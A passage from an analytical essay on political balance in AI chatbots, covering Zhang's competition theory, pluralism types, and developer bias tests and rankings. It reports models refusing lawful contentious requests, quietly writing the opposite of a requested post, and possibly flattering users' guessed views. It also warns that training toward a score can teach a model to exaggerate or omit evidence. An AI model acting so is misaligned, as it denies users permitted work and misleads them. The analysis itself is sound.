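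The board could not determine the cause. Developers may have worried about legal trouble in those countries, or the models may have absorbed the pattern from their training text. A study in *Nature* in May 2026 gives some support to the second explanation. When asked whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT answered in English that China is not generally considered one, and in Chinese that this depends on the definition. A government that controls most of what people publish in a language can affect a model without contacting its developer. The study found no evidence that governments had done this on purpose.

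Competition does little to correct a bias that most developers' models pick up from the same text. The machine-learning specialist Carlos Carrasco-Farré suggested to the Associated Press that developers avoid counting thousands of copies of one official story as thousands of independent voices, and that they test their models in several languages. A rival can also correct a model once someone identifies the gaps, as Perplexity did when it retrained DeepSeek's R1 to discuss subjects that China censors. But Perplexity knew which subjects to look for, whereas a developer may not think to check how its model treats the king of Thailand.

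FDD (2026), a national security think tank, asked the FTC to add foreign influence to its policy. It wants AI companies to disclose the sources that shape their models' answers and to label any answer that relies on media controlled by a hostile state. This label would be easier to apply fairly than one for ideology, because who controls a news agency is usually documented. But it would not cover media controlled by Thailand or Saudi Arabia, which are American partners, even though their rulers are two of the three whom Claude declined to criticize.

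## Balance inside one AI system or across several

A label naming the government behind a news source warns readers, but it doesn't supply the arguments the source left out. The public can get those arguments from several AI systems that each promote a different outlook, as party newspapers did in the 1870s, or from any one system if each presents all the serious positions. People who apply Holmes's reasoning to AI usually have balance across systems in mind, while OpenAI and Anthropic promise balance within one.

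### One question about the border

Suppose someone asks whether the United States should use its military to stop illegal crossings from Mexico. Supporters argue that a country must control who enters it and that troops deter smugglers. Opponents argue that soldiers aren't trained for police work and that the money would be better spent on judges to decide asylum claims. Another objection is legal, because the Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 restricts the use of soldiers to enforce civilian law.

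If balance exists only across systems, one chatbot argues for sending troops and another argues against it. A person who uses only the first chatbot gets the case for troops, possibly a stronger one than a neutral summary would give, and never hears about the judges. Someone who asks both hears two committed advocates, which is close to what Mill wanted.

If each system is balanced, a single answer sets out both cases, and the user doesn't have to do anything more. But the answer may state one case weakly. If the developer's idea of the debate leaves out the 1878 law, the user won't hear about it, and won't be able to tell from the answer's fair tone that anything is missing.

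Suppose 1,000 people ask the question and one in ten consults both chatbots. With one-sided systems, 900 people hear only one side, while balanced systems give all 1,000 both sides. But if both developers overlook the 1878 law, none of the 1,000 hear about it from the balanced systems.

### Zhang's case for relying on competition

Jiawei Zhang, a legal scholar at the Technical University of Munich, defended a version of each approach in 2024. Zhang argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) that regulators tend to overreact to new communications technology and that competition can contain some of the risks they worry about. Chatbots compete with one another and with newspapers, search engines and other outlets, so a newspaper can correct a chatbot's false claim even if no rival chatbot does.

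Zhang thinks this competition can reduce harmful content, bias and misinformation, but is less able to protect privacy or copyright. Zhang opposes banning categories of output, licensing chatbots and dictating what goes into training data, but supports transparency rules, audits and ways of tracing AI output, because these help competition work. When someone sues over a chatbot's answer, Zhang wants courts to ask whether the answer caused tangible harm, and then to weigh the cost of a precaution against the harm it would have prevented.

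Later events give the theory some support. ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief much less after *The Washington Post* asked about it, a case of a competing outlet correcting a chatbot, as Zhang expected. But Claude began citing the site more. Outlets can also correct only the answers they see, and the reporters needed thousands of voter guides to find this problem.

Competition has done less to counter biases that developers share. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found the reluctance to criticize repressive governments in models from five rival developers, so a user who switched between them would often have encountered the same bias. Zhang's paper is more convincing in its support for audits than in its confidence about bias, since an audit was needed to reveal this pattern.

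### The chatbot as a marketplace

In Zhang's *ChatGPT as the Marketplace of Ideas*, the competition takes place inside the model. The training text is the market, and the statements that appear in it most often are the most likely to appear in answers. Zhang calls ChatGPT the closest anyone has come to building a working marketplace of ideas, but finds that it has the marketplace's old flaws. More text doesn't guarantee better answers, popular errors crowd out rare truths, and the people who rate answers bring their own prejudices.

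The comparison is weakest on the point most important to Holmes's argument, that people judge an idea and accept or reject it. Counting how often a sentence appears online involves no such judgment, since a thousand websites may have copied a wrong figure without checking it. Post-training does use judges, but the developer chooses them and tells them what to reward.

Zhang doesn't think that winning this contest makes a chatbot's output true, and argues that truth is the wrong goal for regulating what chatbots say about contested ideas. Zhang instead draws on the legal scholar Joseph Blocher, who holds that free speech should aim at knowledge, meaning beliefs that people have good reasons for. On this view, a chatbot should offer competing viewpoints with the justification for each, and regulators should tolerate a false statement if it rests on sufficient reasons.

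This tolerance makes sense for doctors who blamed ulcers on stress in 1983, because they had evidence for their mistaken view, but not for a chatbot that gives the wrong registration deadline. Zhang's question is about ideas rather than plain facts, and Holmes made roughly the same distinction.

Gemini's short answers in the *Post*'s test showed that the proposal is practical, at least for two sides. Presenting the full range of arguments is harder. In Kim and colleagues' study, a typical model missed about half of people's arguments even when told to vary its own. Justifications can also mislead. The most persuasive models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study gave many reasons, but more of their claims were wrong.

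Zhang also argues that it is unfair to make chatbot developers bear the whole burden, because chatbots reflect the problems of the wider information market rather than create them. The paper's own example of Gemini's racially diverse popes and Vikings partly contradicts this, since those images came from Google's tuning.

### Three kinds of pluralism

Zhang cites *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, a 2024 paper by Taylor Sorensen and colleagues that distinguishes three ways for a model to represent people who disagree.

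An AI model shows Overton pluralism when it presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies that the public considers acceptable at a given time. On the border question, such a model gives the cases for and against troops in one reply.

A model with steerable pluralism can adopt an outlook that someone chooses for it. When asked to answer as a Texas sheriff or a Catholic bishop might, it argues faithfully from that person's values.

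Distributional pluralism means that a model's answers, taken together, match the spread of opinion in some population. If 55 percent of Americans favor sending troops, about 55 percent of the model's answers are in favor.

Only Overton pluralism gives a balanced answer to someone who asks once. A distributional model has the same weakness as a group of one-sided competitors, because its answers are balanced in total but each user gets one opinion. It is useful for simulating a survey but informs voters poorly. It can also repeat mistakes in proportion to how many people believe them. A steerable model gives balance to people who ask it to argue against them, but for everyone else it may support the views they already hold. If it guesses a user's outlook from their wording instead of waiting for a request, steering is hard to distinguish from sycophancy.

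### How developers test for even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) counts five things as bias: dismissing the user's viewpoint, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering one side when several legitimate views exist, and refusing political questions without good reason. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions, five on each of 100 topics, ranging from angrily liberal to angrily conservative. In one question about the border, the user complains about "racist border militarization". In another, the user says the country is being invaded and asks why the military isn't defending it.

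Another OpenAI model graded the answers from 0 (no bias) to 1. The most biased of the older models averaged 0.138, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower than their predecessors. Bias appeared mostly in answers to angry questions, and angry liberal questions produced more bias than angry conservative ones.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That figure is hard to interpret because most conversations aren't about politics. If one response in 1,000 were political, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that one political response in ten was biased. The estimate also excludes answers based on web searches. The *Post* later found that 80 percent of the answers from ChatGPT's model contained only left-leaning arguments. The two results are compatible because the *Post* tested a later model, asked it only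 about disputed policies, and limited it to 30 words.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as treating opposing viewpoints with equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis. Its test uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. For example, one request might ask for an essay defending Democratic health policy and the other for one defending Republican health policy. A grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compares the two responses. If one is three detailed paragraphs and the other a few bullet points, the pair fails.

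Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, xAI's Grok 4 scored 96, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 scored 95 and 94, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89, and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66. Anthropic regards the top four as about equal. But Claude ran with a system prompt that Anthropic had recently updated to encourage even-handedness, while GPT-5 and Gemini ran without a system prompt.

The test measures fairness between two users who ask for opposite things. A system that writes an excellent one-sided essay for each of them gets a perfect score, although neither user sees the other's essay. This is closer to steerable pluralism than to Overton pluralism. Anthropic separately measured how often responses acknowledged opposing views, and the rates were much lower: 46 percent for Opus 4.1, 35 for Sonnet 4.5, 34 for Grok 4 and 31 for Llama 4. Many of the requests asked for persuasion or stories,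 where a counterargument might be unwelcome, so a perfect rate wouldn't be desirable. Still, a high even-handedness score doesn't mean a person who asks one question will get both sides.

AI graders may make the same errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on even-handedness 92 percent of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85 percent of the time. The models may agree more often because they judge better or because they have the same blind spots. However, Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* suggests that Claude gives more weight than GPT-5 to whether the two responses are comparable in substance and presentation.

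The newer results are less detailed. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models performed about as well as earlier ones on tests of bias and integrity. The most informative results that year came from two outside sources, the *Post* and Stray et al. The latter measured approval from both sides, which comes closer to testing whether a person who asks once gets a balanced answer.

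### Ranking systems by free expression

The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University, ranks AI systems by how openly they discuss controversial subjects. For one such ranking, Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) gave each of eight models 64 lawful but contentious requests. Of these, 24 asked for the arguments behind a position and 40 asked for a Facebook post promoting one. The requests covered opposing sides of disputes such as whether transgender athletes should compete in professional women's tournaments. An answer that contradicted the request counted as a refusal.

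Grok 4 accepted every request, and Alibaba's Qwen3 accepted 53 percent. Only Qwen3 and DeepSeek's model refused to explain arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China, such as Taiwan and the Tiananmen massacre. The American and French models explained every position, but all except Grok declined to write some of the posts. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, wrote 58 percent.

The table shows these results beside Anthropic's scores. The two tests used the same Grok, GPT-5 and Llama models but different versions of Gemini and Claude.

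| Developer | Even-handedness in Anthropic's test (%) | Requests accepted by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues' count (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 97 | 91 |
| xAI | 96 | 100 |
| Anthropic | 94–95 | 73 |
| OpenAI | 89 | 80 |
| Meta | 66 | 95 |

Meta's model did much worse on Anthropic's measure. A model can argue for either side when asked and still argue better for one of them, so answering both requests is only part of balance.

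The acceptance rates rose after 2024, when Google's model had accepted 46 percent of a smaller set of requests, Anthropic's 36 percent and OpenAI's 71 percent. Zhang's theory would predict this, because users notice and dislike refusals. But political pressure also favored higher acceptance rates, and the models had improved in general, so competition may not explain the whole increase.

A model can also accept a request for one opinion and write the opposite. In a companion chapter to the one by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton generated questions from news headlines and asked models for posts answering yes and posts answering no. No model refused outright. But when asked for a post answering no, the GPT and DeepSeek models wrote one answering yes 22 percent of the time. The reverse happened in 11 percent of cases for GPT and 13 percent for DeepSeek.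 GPT, for example, resisted writing posts against free speech principles. Greene and Shapiro attribute these differences mainly to the companies' design choices, because they think large commercial models probably learn from similar text.

In *When it Comes to AI, the Market for Truth Outperforms the Ministry*, published in the Republican policy magazine *Ripon Forum*, Mattox and Krosse use the work of the think tank The Future of Free Speech to argue for competition. They write that governments have rarely been champions of truth and that China's rules show what happens when officials control AI. The think tank's *That Violates My Policies* ranks six jurisdictions, with the United States first and China last. Mattox and Krosse want AI models ranked regularly so that developers will compete to do better. They point to the free speech group FIRE's rankings of American colleges, where the top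 score rose from 64 percent in 2020 to nearly 80 percent in the 2026 edition.

Rankings could help with a weakness of the market, since few users compare systems themselves. The college scores are modest evidence for this, because a college can learn to do well on a ranking without changing much else. A developer could do the same with 64 published requests. Mattox and Krosse also describe the ranking as the start of a "truth-seeking scorecard," but it doesn't measure accuracy. Grok's perfect score shows that it would argue both that COVID-19 leaked from a Chinese laboratory and that the virus didn't, so at least one of those posts was wrong. A buyer would need a separate accuracy score to know which system to believe.

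### Competition for something other than market share

In *Communication Bias in Large Language Models*, Kuenzler and Schmid (2025) doubt that ordinary commercial competition will produce balance. They define communication bias as a model's systematic favoring of some social, cultural or political perspectives, which can happen without any false statements. They find that Europe's main laws on AI and online platforms address this bias only incidentally. The AI Act focuses on checks before release, and the Digital Services Act focuses on illegal or harmful material on large platforms.

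They want more competition, partly because officials could use rules about content to push their own politics. But they think competition should serve "a broad spectrum of communicative needs" and not be just a contest for market share. They see a moral hazard in the current market because companies profit from attention and lose little when users come away misinformed. A chatbot could win most of the market by pleasing the majority while serving a rancher on the border or an asylum lawyer badly.

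Their remedy is to combine competition with user control over how developers collect data, train models and evaluate answers. They would let outside researchers audit the models, give authorities power to act on users' complaints, and bring large language models explicitly under the EU's Digital Markets Act.

The effect of user control would depend on its form. If each person could adjust a private chatbot, many might choose one that agreed with them, since the participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment preferred the default to a version that put accuracy first. A panel of users with different politics would find it harder to agree on flattery. It could ask whether the rancher and the lawyer each recognized their own case in the answer, which can't be learned from sales figures. Kuenzler and Schmid don't say how such panels would choose their members or settle disagreements.

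### False balance

An answer can mislead by treating a settled question as open. Suppose a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism, and a chatbot gives one paragraph to Andrew Wakefield's 1998 study and another to a study that found no link. Each sentence may be true, but the parent will probably conclude that scientists are evenly divided. *The Lancet* retracted Wakefield's study in 2010, and the World Health Organization's reviewers found no causal link. The old fairness doctrine, which made broadcasters air opposing views, could mislead audiences in a similar way.

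Developers reply that they don't want to give every view equal time. Under Anthropic's rules, Claude should stay factually accurate on any topic and represent several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking. A chatbot following these rules should tell the parent that vaccines don't cause autism. If the parent asks whether schools should require vaccination, it should present both sides, because people who agree on the science still disagree about parental authority.

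That reply works better for the written rules than for the test. Anthropic's grader checks whether the two responses in a pair offer similarly strong evidence, and some of the requests are for research that supports a position. If the research mostly supports one side, an honest model will probably score worse on that pair than one that exaggerates the weak case or leaves out part of the strong one. This problem could be small because the scores are averaged over all pairs, but a developer that trained a model toward 100 percent would be training it to exaggerate or omit evidence in such cases.

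Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues also distinguish between asking a chatbot a question and asking it to write an argument. They think a chatbot can reasonably answer a question about whether COVID-19 leaked from a laboratory with either the most reliable information or the range of views. When someone asks for a post arguing that it did, they want the chatbot to be much slower to refuse, and they favor helping while adding relevant information. This lets a person make a case without the chatbot endorsing it, though people who read the post won't see any caveats the chatbot gave the person who requested it.

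Consensus is sometimes wrong, as it was about the cause of ulcers. A chatbot in 1983 could have said that most specialists blamed stress and acid while two Australian researchers suspected a bacterium, and then stated how much evidence each view had. Reporting the weight of opinion along with the dissent takes one more sentence and avoids both false balance and false certainty.

### Who decides which views are serious

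OpenAI penalizes one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist," so somebody has to decide which viewpoints are legitimate. OpenAI took its topics from the platforms of the major American parties and from prominent cultural disputes. That is a sensible way to find what most voters argue about, but it may miss positions that neither party holds. For instance, some libertarians want to let nearly anyone cross the border to work, and a debate framed by the two platforms leaves that view out.

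The public could decide instead, but it doesn't fully share the developers' judgment. OpenAI compared people's rankings of answers with rankings that a model made from the company's written rules, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Disagreements were most common over political content, sexual or graphic material, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, which include some of the cases where seriousness is in dispute. Officials could also decide, as they might in practice under the FTC's proposal, but that brings back the problem Holmes started with.

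Zhang's answer is to ask for the reasons behind a view. A chatbot can include the libertarian position because economists have published arguments for it, and leave out a claim that the border doesn't exist. Somebody still has to judge the reasons, but critics can dispute a judgment about evidence more easily than a bare list of acceptable opinions. Anthropic adds a standard for presenting views, an "Ideological Turing Test" that Claude should pass by describing each side in terms that side would recognize and support. Outsiders can check this by showing the description to people who hold the view. Steerable systems also let a libertarian who finds the standard answer too narrow ask for the missing case, but a user who has never heard of that case won't know to ask.

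### Relying on one developer's idea of balance

A developer can change what its system treats as balanced without asking anyone. Anthropic says its system prompt can substantially affect Claude's answers, and it updates the prompt regularly. OpenAI reorganized its rules around five values in October 2026, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, judged the new rules similar to the old ones in philosophy and practice, but users had no vote on whether the rules would stay similar.

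Developers also have their own interests. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) lists protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among its goals. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic publicized its work on neutrality as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI." Anthropic had been training for even-handedness since early 2024, so the aim did not originate with the administration. But a company under pressure from one party has a reason to notice that party's complaints first, and it might notice different complaints under a different president.

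Publishing their tests is the best safeguard developers have offered. Anthropic released its questions and its grader's instructions so that anyone can rerun the test or change it. It also hopes the industry will adopt a shared standard for measuring political bias. A shared standard would make scores easier to compare and stop each company from choosing the test on which it does best, but it could also give every developer the same blind spots.

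Suppose each developer's idea of the border debate has a 30 percent chance of leaving out the 1878 law. If three developers decide independently, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.3³, or 2.7 percent. If all three train toward one standard, that chance can be as high as 30 percent. A person who uses a single chatbot faces the same 30 percent risk either way. But when the systems differ, a reporter or a rival who compares them has a good chance of finding the omission and publicizing it.
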